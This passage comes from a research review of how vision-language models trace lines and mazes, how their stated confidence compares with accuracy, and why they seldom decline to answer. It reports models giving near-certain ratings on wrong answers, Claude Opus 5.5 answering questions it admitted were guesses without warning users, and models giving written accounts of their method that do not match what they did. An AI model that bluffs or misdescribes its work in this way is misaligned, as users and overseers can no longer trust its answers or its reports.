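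Petrova and colleagues attribute the missing answers partly to the model running out of its reasoning budget. They do not know how many more tokens it would have needed, or whether its answers would have been right. For some users, a missing answer is better than a wrong one, because a person who gets no answer about a cable knows to check it by hand.

More reasoning did not help Gemini 3.1 Pro. With its reasoning effort set automatically, it used 1,527 reasoning tokens per drawing, compared with 663 at its low setting, and scored slightly lower on the full benchmark.

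### Telling the model how to trace

Hong and colleagues used Swirl to test whether the models fail because they choose a poor method, in which case clear instructions should keep them on the line. One prompt contained a procedure written by a person: start at S, go to the dot that a continuous line connects to the current one, ignore dots that are merely close, and repeat. Three other prompts gave each model tracing procedures it had written itself when shown a loose spiral.

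The models' procedures were sensible. One of GPT-5.4's tells the reader to stay on the same unbroken stroke where lines come close, and to ignore dots on adjacent ones. The results on the tightest spirals nevertheless changed little (percent correct):

| Model | Standard prompt | Human procedure | Model's own three procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 51.0, 75.0, 74.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 | 61.5 | 67.0, 74.0, 73.0 |
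| Kimi K3 | 19.5 | 29.0 | 23.0, 21.5, 16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5, 1.0, 1.5 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0, 0.5, 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5, 0.0, 0.0 |

Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because the human procedure raised its score by 9 to 13.5 points at every density. Some instructions lowered scores substantially, even on easy drawings. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's own procedures cut its score on loose spirals from 65.5% to 32.5%.

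The models can correctly describe how to trace a line, but on tight spirals they go back to using rings and angles. An instruction such as "follow the continuous line" helps only if the model can tell where the line continues. Probes of the vision encoder suggest that this information weakens when other lines are near.

Under those conditions, extra text can make the answer worse, because the model has to write about places it cannot make out. Kancheti, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, found signs of this in more general spatial questions, such as which object is closer. They tested 17 models on 13 benchmarks, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy by about 3% on average. In one test, they replaced each picture with a plain gray image and added the option "cannot determine". Qwen2.5-VL-7B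 chose that option 76.4% of the time when it answered directly and 43.4% when it reasoned first. Another model, ViGoRL, gave coordinates for a cave and some trees in a gray image.

None of those benchmarks tests line tracing, and most of the models were small. For five OpenAI models, the effect of reasoning was slight, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The study is a reason to doubt that reasoning in text helps with every visual task, but it does not contradict the large gains GPT-5.4 made on spirals or GPT-5.5 made on mazes.

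### Is a written search "visual planning"?

Rodríguez Salgado argues that a model can score high on mazes without planning visually. On this view, models turn the image into text and search the text by brute force, while people trace a route through the image in seconds.

There is good evidence that the Claude models solve mazes by copying them into a grid and searching it step by step. Their written reasoning contains the grid, and their scores jump when someone gives them a correct one. When Rodríguez Salgado told models to trace the path visually instead of building a grid or searching step by step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started listing rows and columns anyway. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the usual one, but its reasoning is hidden, so it is unclear whether it followed the instruction. GPT and Gemini models plausibly use the same method as Claude, judging from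 their token counts and their failures on large mazes.

The contrast with people is weaker, since neither searching step by step nor taking a few seconds sets the model apart from them. *Effects of maze appearance on maze solving* (Semizer, Yu and colleagues, 2025) says people typically solve a maze in their heads by following a path to a junction, choosing a branch, going back from dead ends and remembering which branches they have tried. It cites experiments in which people took longer when the route was longer or had more turns. MazeBench includes no human timings, but in a different navigation task, reported in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, participants solved 95% of the mazes in under 20 seconds. GPT-5.5 at low effort averaged 13.5 seconds on MazeBench, though the mazes differ too much for a direct comparison.

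People and models do work on different material, however. People keep looking at the maze as they search. Semizer and colleagues point out that people can see part of the path ahead, or notice the exit, while looking elsewhere. They also found that solving time changed with the thickness of the paths and the waviness of the walls, even when the layout stayed the same. Once a model has copied the grid correctly, the look of the walls no longer matters.

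Someone who only wants a route through a maze has little reason to care how the model found it, and can check a written search line by line. But the method matters for predicting whether the skill will carry over to another picture. GPT-5.5's 96% depends on square cells that it can count and write down, so a technician can infer very little from it about whether the model could follow one white cable through a pile of others.

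## How far does stated confidence part from accuracy?

In the VMaze-20 test, models draw a route through a maze and rate how sure they are that it is correct. Three of the four models tested almost never got the maze right, yet every rating they gave was 99% or 100%. In tests on other visual tasks, models also state high confidence whether they are right or wrong, and many answer even when the image does not show what the question is about.

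### Describing, rating and declining

A model can describe a trace fluently without stating how confident it is. On BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro described the path of a line in detail and still named the wrong bin. The models that Hong and colleagues tested wrote sensible tracing instructions but gained little from following them. Nobody asked these models how likely they were to be right.

Verbalized confidence is a model's statement, in words or numbers, of how likely its answer is to be right. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) gives the example "my confidence is 8/10". Researchers can also calculate confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures something different from verbalized confidence.

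Declining means giving no answer because the evidence is insufficient. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with questions about videos, scores "I'm not entirely sure, but it appears to go left" as an answer because the model still commits to a direction. A missing answer doesn't always mean the model declined, since GPT-5.4 Pro left many TraversalBench drawings unanswered partly because it ran out of reasoning budget.

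### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. When a well-calibrated model says 80%, it is right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, as Fauzan and Surya (2026) do in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* They then compare confidence with accuracy in each bin:

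ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, and the other two terms are the share of correct answers and the average confidence in that bin. An ECE of 0 means that average confidence equals accuracy in every bin. A model that is always 100% sure and always wrong has an ECE of 1.

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) defines AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen error, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about whether an answer is right, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

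Suppose a model traces ten cables, gives 95% confidence each time, and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35. The six right answers and four wrong ones form 24 tied pairs, so the AUROC is 0.5. Ten answers are enough to show overconfidence here, because a model that was right 95% of the time would get six or fewer right in only about one in a thousand sets of ten.

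The table adds two other models that get the same six cables right.

| Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.37 | 1 |

The model that always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cables to check. The model in the last row has the worst ECE, yet a user who rechecked every answer below 90% would catch all four errors. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out that a model can be well calibrated but bad at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, or the reverse.

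Real models can come close to the first row. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 55.6% of 2,000 general questions about images correctly, with an average confidence of 0.999. Every answer fell into the top bin, and the ECE was 0.443. The confidence came from token probabilities, which may be very high partly because the answers were short.

### VMaze-20

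*Understanding Space by Large Language Models*, by Domijan and Ibrišagić, describes VMaze-20, in which a model has to find a path from X to Y and draw it on the image without crossing a wall. They ran the tests in January and published the full results in August 2026.

The set has 20 mazes, ten with the start and exit at opposite corners and ten with them on opposite sides of the vertical midline. The researchers blocked the exit in half of each group. The prompt asked for a blue line from X to Y, or a statement that no valid path existed, and then the model's confidence that it had succeeded, as a percentage. Each model received every maze five times with an English prompt and five times with a Croatian one, for 100 trials per language. The models ran at the highest reasoning setting.

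| Model | Correct, English / Croatian (%) | Trials with a rating | Stated confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0 / 0 | 3 | 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0 / 0 | All but 12 | 99–100 |
| Gemini 3 | 3 / 2 | Fewer than half | 100 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 99 / 100 | All | 93–99 |

A model that always answered that no path existed would have scored 50%. Grok and ChatGPT-4o scored zero, so neither correctly identified a blocked maze in 100 attempts.

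The researchers inspected every picture and sorted the errors into five types, though one picture could contain several. The table gives percentages for the English and Croatian prompts.

| Error | Grok | ChatGPT-4o | Gemini 3 | ChatGPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drew a different maze | 13 / 8 | 44 / 16 | 57 / 60 | 0 / 0 |
| Did not connect X and Y | 41 / 44 | 24 / 24 | 12 / 14 | 0 / 0 |
| Crossed a wall | 96 / 96 | 89 / 95 | 40 / 34 | 0 / 0 |
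| Drew along a wall | 15 / 22 | 57 / 68 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gave no answer | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 8 / 2 | 1 / 0 |

Anyone who looks at the picture can see most of these errors, such as a blue line that runs through a wall or a maze that has changed.

The researchers conclude that language models have no adequate internal representation of their spatial abilities and guess when asked to rate themselves. The evidence of overconfidence is strong for ChatGPT-4o. It gave 188 ratings, all 99% or 100%, without one correct answer, so its ECE is close to the maximum of 1. Grok gave only three ratings, which are too few to support any conclusion about it. Gemini 3 may have omitted ratings when it was less confident, so the ratings it gave may overstate its confidence.

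The researchers also report that the confidence scale ran from 50% to 100%, although the prompt they quote does not mention this. If the models were given that scale, they had no way to rate an answer as probably wrong. That would still not explain why their ratings were at the top of the scale rather than the bottom.

VMaze-20 provides almost no evidence about discrimination. AUROC requires both right and wrong answers, but Grok and ChatGPT-4o had no right answers, and ChatGPT-5.2's only failure was one missing answer. ChatGPT-5.2's confidence ratings were close to its accuracy, but they would also have been close if it gave about 95% on every task. To test whether its ratings are higher for right answers than for wrong ones, researchers would need mazes that it solves only about half the time.

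The models also produced their pictures in different ways. ChatGPT-5.2's responses described separating the black walls from the white corridors, treating the white pixels as a network and running breadth-first search. Some named A*, a search algorithm that also uses an estimate of the remaining distance. This account is plausible because its paths ran right beside the walls, as shortest paths through pixels tend to do. The other models apparently generated new images. If a language model passes the drawing to an image generator, its rating may refer to the intended route rather than the finished picture. The researchers do not report whether any model checked its picture. The comparison is therefore partly between a search program and image generators, so it cannot show that models that trace more accurately also judge their own traces better.

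Domijan and Ibrišagić later gave ChatGPT-5.2 new tests on tracing contours and telling inside from outside. It made no errors, but they do not report the number of trials or any confidence ratings.

### Ratings on other visual tasks

The closest measurement to line tracing comes from a study of networks. *Visualization Biases MLLM's Decision Making in Network Data Tasks* (Brand, Förster and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B could tell if a network has a bridge, a single connection whose removal would split the network in two. Each model saw 200 networks, half of them with a bridge. The models always got a text table of the connections, and in some trials they also got a picture of the network drawn as points and lines. They had to choose one of two answers and rate their confidence from 1 to 5 on a single line, which left no room to reason.

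Accuracy was between 47% and 53% in every format, close to chance. On a confidence scale of 1 to 5, GPT-4.1 still chose 5 in 78% of trials and Qwen in 69%. Average confidence was the same for right and wrong answers, at 4.5 for GPT-4.1 and about 4.6 for Qwen. These ratings are not probabilities, so they do not give an expected calibration error (ECE), but the equal averages suggest that they do little or nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

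The answers depended mostly on how the picture looked. With one common layout, GPT-4.1 reported a bridge in every network that had one and in 95% of those that did not. With a circular layout, both models usually answered that there was no bridge.

Xiao and colleagues measured models' stated confidence on 13 visual reasoning benchmarks, none of them about line tracing. Before any calibration training, Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 51.6% accuracy, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.421 and an AUROC of 0.524. The figures for the 8-billion-parameter version were 61.0%, 0.401 and 0.553. Both models' stated confidence was therefore far too high and barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

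A model can have a low ECE because the test is easy. On CLEVR, which has questions about simple shapes, the 4-billion-parameter model was right 92.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.025. On MathVision, which has difficult problems, it was right 17.1% of the time and had an ECE of 0.794. An equally accurate model that said "95%" to every question would have nearly the same ECE on each test. The 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC was close to 0.5 on both, so its good calibration on CLEVR is no reason to trust its confidence ratings on other tests.

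Poor images do not necessarily lower stated confidence. According to *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the average confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 image conditions, including one with poor light where its accuracy was 22%. Fauzan and Surya added artificial fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models to identify an object marked with a red box. In the thickest fog, four of the models performed no better than chance but stated average confidences from 61% to 100%. (The fifth was underconfident throughout.)

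In *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning* (2026), a program uses a model's own confidence and separate geometric checks of the image to predict which of the model's spatial answers are right. The checks carried 87.4% of the weight and the model's confidence 12.7%. The program's benefit was modest, with 60% accuracy on the 61.9% of answers it rated most likely to be right, compared with 49% to 54% without it.

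Most of these models are small or more than a year old. The results show that the problem is common, but not how large it is in the best models of late 2026.

### Will a model decline?

A model that states high confidence may still decline to answer if it has the option. Fauzan and Surya also ran their fog test with an extra choice, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The models chose it more often as the fog thickened, roughly in step with how much their accuracy fell, but most still stated high confidence. When the option was only "I don't know", one model was slower to use it. For these models, an option that names the problem is a better warning of likely error than a stated confidence percentage.

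Stronger models do not always choose "cannot determine" when an image shows too little to answer a question. In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed furniture in front of objects in computer-generated rooms. When less than 5% of an object was visible, "cannot determine" was one of the choices and the right answer to questions about the object's size or position. GPT-5.4 chose it 21.1% of the time, slightly less often than random guessing would (23.3%). Gemini 3 Flash chose it 51.4% of the time. GPT-4o chose it most often, at 63.6%, but it also got the fewest answerable questions right (43.7%).

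When a prompt urged caution by telling GPT-5-mini to check whether the object was visible, the model's correct refusals rose from 8.4% to 30.4%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 66.2% to 54.7%.

More recently, in *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models move through photographs of real rooms for up to 40 steps, then answer questions about distances and directions. For 63 questions, the researchers hid one of the objects in every view, so the right response was to decline to answer. The table gives the results in percent. The human participants were given suitable views and did not have to find them.

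| | Overall score | Answerable questions attempted | Score on those attempts | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.5 | 98.4 | 83.9 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 100 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 68.7 | 87.4 | 81.5 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 61.2 | 95.3 | 67.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 55.1 | 60.8 | 87.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 45.2 | 79.2 | 56.7 | 50.3 |
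| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3 | 72.4 | 55.3 | 44.4 |

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score of any model and never declined to answer. In 37.4% of its runs, however, it noted that it had not seen an object and answered anyway, for example writing "table never seen, so Q2 and Q3 are guesses". The scoring rewards this because a guess on an answerable question may receive credit, while declining receives none. A refusal rate of zero therefore does not prove that a model failed to detect its uncertainty, but a user who sees only the final answer gets no warning.

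GPT-6.1 Terra declined to answer most of the unanswerable questions, but also 39% of the answerable ones. Many of those refusals were reasonable, because the model could see only the starting images and the nine latest ones, and the relevant image was often no longer among them.

All three of these tests give the model the option of declining to answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) objects that offering this option measures whether a model can judge if a question is answerable when prompted to, not whether it declines on its own. Someone who asks which lamp a plug feeds will rarely add "or say that you can't tell". In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested three leading models on 2,079 samples and found that they rarely declined under standard prompts. The models did decline when the image or text they needed was absent, but tried to make sense of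 degraded or contradictory evidence. A tangle of cables is closer to degraded or contradictory evidence, since every cable may be visible and only the connections unclear. Models may therefore decline even less often on tangled lines than on hidden objects.

### Predicting failure beforehand

A warning that a model will fail would be most useful before it starts. Researchers don't appear to have published a test that asks models to predict whether they will fail at line tracing, but in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) asked models about 13 other kinds of visual task, such as counting objects and reading charts. They showed each model two example questions of one kind and asked what percentage of 100 new ones it would get right. They then compared its predictions with its actual scores on 11 of the 13 kinds.

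On average, 26 open models predicted a score of 84% but got 72%. Their predictions also identified the harder of two tasks only 52% of the time, weighted by the size of the difference between the tasks. The average scores of the other models identified it 94% of the time. The scores of similar models are therefore a better guide to which tasks will be hard for a model than its own predictions.

Some of the newer commercial models were underconfident. Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted 18 points less than it scored, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 points less. GPT-6.1 Terra's average prediction of 86% was close to its score of 87% because its errors on different tasks cancelled out. Its lowest prediction was for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%, one of its best results.

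All 27 open models in this part of the study also underestimated how much their counting accuracy would fall as the number of objects grew, and 22 of them predicted nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. Tracing accuracy also drops when lines are crowded. Asking a model to predict its scores on loose and tight spirals before it starts would show whether its predictions account for that drop.

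## Why does a model that has lost the line still sound sure?

On VMaze-20, ChatGPT-4o rated its confidence in its answers at 99% or 100% and got none of them right. No published experiment seems to explain such high confidence in line tracing. Research on other visual tasks and on language models in general suggests five causes, which can all operate at once. Some apply to tracing much more directly than others.

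### Does the rating depend on the reasoning?

Models usually write their confidence rating after their reasoning and answer, so the rating could reflect how the work went. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, using Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters that rated their confidence from 0 to 10. To detect small changes, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each of the eleven ratings. If a model puts 70% on "9" and 30% on "8", its expected confidence is 8.7 out of 10, or 0.87.

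One experiment replaced the model's description of the image, its reasoning or its answer with alternatives, and compared the ratings. A difference of 0.1 or less, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), counted as practically no change. With the smaller model and four sets of mathematical problems, the ratings showed practically no change in about 40% of comparisons for image descriptions, 58% to 72% for answers and 18% to 23% for reasoning.

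The result for image descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Yang and colleagues told another model to write alternatives that described the image differently but stayed consistent with it. Two accurate descriptions should get the same rating, and two wrong answers should get similarly low ones.

A better test compares correct text with flawed text. Yang and colleagues took about 18,300 questions from ten benchmarks and prepared a correct image description, line of reasoning and answer for each. They then made flawed copies with one error in one of the three parts, such as a wrong number or color in the description. They call the average effect on confidence a trajectory-grounding score (TGS), because "trajectory" is their word for everything the model writes before the rating:

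TGS-pair = confidence after the correct text − confidence after the flawed text

The score can range from −1 to 1. It was 0.059 for the smaller model and 0.084 for the larger one, so an error lowered confidence by only 6 to 8 percentage points on average. Errors in the image description generally made the least difference. Some of the errors are hard to spot. When the researchers asked a different model which version was flawed, it was right 72% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So even a careful reader would score well below 1, but probably well above 0.08.

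Yang and colleagues also blocked the rating step from using a random 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the reasoning text, while leaving the answer visible. Confidence fell modestly as they hid more of the reasoning, then rose again when they hid all of it. They conclude that the models hardly use their reasoning when they rate their confidence.

That conclusion is a little too strong for the ordinary models. Their confidence was 4 points (smaller model) and 8 points (larger model) lower with all the reasoning hidden than with all of it visible, so the reasoning did affect their confidence. Confidence may have dipped in between simply because text with three quarters of its words missing looks more broken than no text at all. Hiding everything raised confidence above its starting level only in models with extra training to improve their ratings, and only by 1 to 2 points.

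The last experiment used the models' own expressions of doubt, such as "wait", "let me recheck" and "I made a mistake". At least one of these appeared in 22.5% of the smaller model's responses. The researchers cut off the response at two points, just before the phrase and after the sentence that followed it, then compared the confidence ratings for the same final answer. In 78.5% of cases, confidence changed by no more than 2 points, and it did not systematically decrease. In one example, the model expressed doubt six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence at 9 out of 10.

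A phrase like "wait" often introduces a correction, which may justify higher confidence. This could explain why confidence did not fall on average, but not why it so rarely changed.

These models were small and answered mathematical and general questions about images. Yang and colleagues found similarly low scores for InternVL3.5-8B, but its language model also comes from the Qwen3 family. None of the tests involved following a line, so applying the results to tracing is an inference. The inference is plausible because the image description affected the ratings least, and a trace consists almost entirely of statements about the image. If a model switches to a neighboring wire halfway through its list of dots, its rating may hardly change.

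Hesitation in a model's text might be a better warning of mistakes than its confidence rating, since Hong and colleagues found more hesitation on tight spirals, where models made more mistakes.

### Confidence when the image is damaged or missing

A model's confidence could also stay high because it responds too little to the image. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) added increasing noise to the parts of images that contained the evidence for an answer. Accuracy fell sharply, while average confidence stayed almost level. They calculated confidence from word probabilities, not a stated rating.

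They also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, a set of difficult maths problems with images, and damaged the images in four ways. Noise and covered areas lowered the confidence score slightly, by 0.32 and 0.24, while a changed viewpoint and a mosaic effect raised it slightly, by 0.09 and 0.11. The score uses logarithms of probabilities, so these are not percentages. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose by less than 2 points in every condition, which suggests that the model lost few correct answers because of the damage. It got only about 23% of the original problems right, so it had few correct answers to lose. The first experiment is better evidence because a large fall in confidence was not warranted here.

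Xiao and colleagues ran a more drastic test using stated confidence. They removed the images from DynaMath, a set of mathematical problems, and kept the text. Qwen3-VL-4B's average confidence fell from 0.926 but was still 0.698, even though the questions depended on the missing images. The fog tests by Fauzan and Surya are consistent with this result.

A model that lowered its confidence for every blurred or missing image could still be overconfident about a sharp photograph of ten tangled white cables. To avoid this, its confidence would also have to reflect how clearly the image shows where each cable continues. Probes suggest that information about where a line continues weakens inside the vision encoder when similar lines are close by, but researchers have not checked whether the model's stated confidence also falls.

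### Expected answers

A model may also give an answer it has learned to expect, whatever the image shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, giving dogs a fifth leg, adding a fourth stripe to an Adidas-style logo, and removing stars from flags. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

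The five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered set, they answered an average of 17.05% correctly, and 75.70% of their answers matched the familiar version instead. When a picture had an extra leg, they counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time.

Two changes to the images support the idea that expectation causes these errors. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, which helps to identify the subject, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell to 35.12%. When they wrote the subject's name on the image, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. A linear probe could also read the number of legs from the vision encoder with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoder had captured this information. Telling the models to rely only on the image hardly helped.

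In one task involving simple lines, the models saw classic optical illusions, including one that makes parallel lines look tilted, and versions redrawn so that the textbook answer was wrong. They were right only 23.74% of the time on the redrawn versions, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized the illusion and gave its usual answer.

A model can't have read which lamp a plug feeds in a particular tangle of cables, so this cause should matter most for famous transit maps, standard circuits and familiar diagrams. However, a pattern within an image can also create an expectation. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models answered correctly about that cell 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern. Something similar may happen when a model treats a spiral as a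 set of separate rings, which are more regular.

Vo and colleagues call the models overconfident partly because o3 used no reasoning tokens on 36.1% of the questions. This evidence is indirect, since they did not collect confidence ratings and a model might skip reasoning for other reasons.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) collected confidence ratings from models asked to tell real legal evidence from AI-generated evidence. For all four models, higher confidence went with lower accuracy. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 and only 29% at level 7, which it chose far more often. The study also notes that a different decision threshold could in principle reduce the models' errors, so they may have leaned toward one of the two answers by default. A default answer given with high confidence would produce this pattern, but the study does not establish this as the cause.

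### Why guessing pays

Developers train and compare models with tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to guess. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever *p* is above zero.

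Suppose two models are asked to trace 100 tangled cables, each leading to one of five lamps. Both trace the same 60 cables and lose track of the other 40. For those 40, the cautious model answers "I don't know", while the other picks a lamp at random and gets 8 right. The table shows their total scores under three scoring rules.

| Points for a wrong answer | Cautious model | Guessing model |
|---|---|---|
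| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| −1 | 60 | 36 |
| −3 | 60 | −28 |

The guessing model ranks higher under the usual rule (first row), even though it gave 32 wrong answers and the cautious model gave none. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

They propose to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

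*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points. (Their paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 points on average, and a one-in-five guess loses 2.2.

Training often gives a model no credit for declining to answer. Xiao and colleagues describe the standard form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, in which a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0. Tests of tracing use exact-match accuracy, which gives no credit for declining either. GPT-5.4 Pro's missing answers on TraversalBench counted against it just as wrong ones would have.

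Kalai and colleagues also show why models make such errors. They compare answering a multiple-choice question with judging whether proposed answers are right, when half of the proposals are right and half are wrong. For a question with *C* options, they prove that a model's error rate in answering is at least 2(1 − 1/*C*) times the lowest error rate that any model of the same type could achieve in judging. If no model of that type can tell the five lamps apart, it will misjudge half of the proposals, so the error rate in answering is at least 1.6 × 0.5, or 80%, the same as for blind guessing.

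"Why Language Models Hallucinate" includes an example that resembles tracing a line, because the answer is in the input. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and to give the number if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Language models receive text in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as separate letters, just as a vision-language model may receive two cables in one visual token. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one D. Spelling works because the model can recover the letters from the chunks, but a vision-language model can recover the course of a cable only if the visual tokens still contain it.

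OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that the tests contribute to false answers only indirectly, by giving developers a reason to prefer models that guess. Claude Opus 5.5's admitted guesses in *Seeking in Space* suggest that this incentive can also affect a model that does detect a problem.

This argument explains why a model answers, but not why it reports "99%" confidence, since the usual tests don't score confidence ratings. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers an explanation for the confident tone. Many developers train models to produce the kind of responses that people prefer when comparing them. People often prefer fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, so a model can get a higher reward for a plausible invention than for answering "I don't know". This probably affects answers about images too, but the evidence is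 general and does not show how much it contributes to confident errors in tracing lines.

Changing the scoring would help only if the model is less confident when it has lost a cable. If its confidence is the same for good and bad traces, a penalty for wrong answers will make it decline to answer more often, but not specifically on the questions it would get wrong.

### Can the written account be trusted?

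A detailed description of a route sounds sure even without a confidence rating. In BabyVision, Gemini 3 Pro described a route to the wrong bin as if it had followed the line there, but it may have chosen the bin first and then written a route to fit.

Yang and colleagues cite two earlier results on this question, neither of which concerns lines. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that step-by-step reasoning can hide the usual signs that a model is making something up. The nearest evidence on line tracing itself is that models can write a sound tracing procedure and still fail to carry it out.

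Written reasoning is not always misleading, however. When Claude Opus 4.6 miscopied a maze, its text showed the mistakes, and its later search used the miscopied grid. On tight spirals, several models described rings instead of claiming to follow the line. The text is more likely to reflect the real process when later steps depend on it, as a maze search depends on the written grid. Later steps may not depend on a description of one short line, because the model can name an endpoint without it.

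*Can AI solve a maze?*, a blog post by fffej, gives an anecdotal example of what a false account can look like. Claude models explored a maze using text commands to move and list the available exits, and received no image. Claude Haiku described a systematic depth-first search, which follows each branch to its end before trying the next, but it kept going back over the same paths. Claude Opus reached the exit of a maze of about 10 × 10 cells after a prompt told it to keep a map. It attributed its success to "systematic depth-first exploration with backtracking", but its final map shows one position in two different places. The post describes a handful of runs and gives no count of how often this happened.

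A user who reads such an account can't easily tell whether it describes the actual line or is made up. For a traced line, the only real check is to compare the description with the picture.

### Attempts at repair

Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 1,936 pairs of images, one clean and one with noise over the important parts. The training rewarded the model for being more confident with the clean image, and for being confident when right and unsure when wrong. The model's confidence then fell much more when images were damaged, by 0.86 to 1.39 on the logarithmic score. But it was still badly overconfident about undamaged images, and its ECE on the undamaged MathVision problems hardly improved, from 64.6% to 62.2%.

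Xiao and colleagues note that a wrong answer can come from misreading the image or from faulty reasoning about it. Their method, VL-Calibration, has the model describe the image and rate that description, then reason and rate the reasoning. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which stays close to the lower one. If the model rates its description at 0.3 and its reasoning at 0.9, the result is 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average. This suits line tracing, where the reasoning is trivial and almost all the risk of error comes from misreading the image.

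Nobody has labeled thousands of image descriptions as right or wrong, so Xiao and colleagues estimate how reliable each one is. They measure how much the model's word probabilities change when they hide 80% of the image, and how strongly the model favors its chosen words over alternatives. A description gets a high estimate if it depends on the image and the model strongly favors its wording. Training pushes the model's rating of how well it saw the image toward this estimate, and its overall confidence toward 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

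Across 13 benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B's ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098, its AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763, and its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. With the images removed from DynaMath, its average confidence was now 0.218 instead of 0.698. Much of the drop in ECE does not depend on the new idea, since the best existing training method had already reached 0.167. Asking for two ratings made almost no difference by itself (0.164). The further drop to 0.098 came from training the visual rating against the estimate.

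That estimate could be wrong for the errors that matter in tracing, such as moving onto a neighboring cable. A model that makes this error is still using the image, and it may strongly favor the wrong continuation. Hong and colleagues found that models that got a spiral wrong twice often gave the same wrong order both times. If the model strongly favors a wrong answer, the estimate would be high and training would push the visual rating up, while the penalty for confidence in wrong answers would push it down. Xiao and colleagues did not test line tracing, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

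Yang and colleagues object that better-calibrated ratings need not reflect the model's actual reasoning. They compared Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration, using TGS-pair and a second score based on hiding the reasoning:

TGS-self = confidence with the reasoning visible − confidence with all of it hidden

The table gives each measure before and after the training. The ten benchmarks are mostly mathematical, while MM-Vet and GQA contain broader questions about images.

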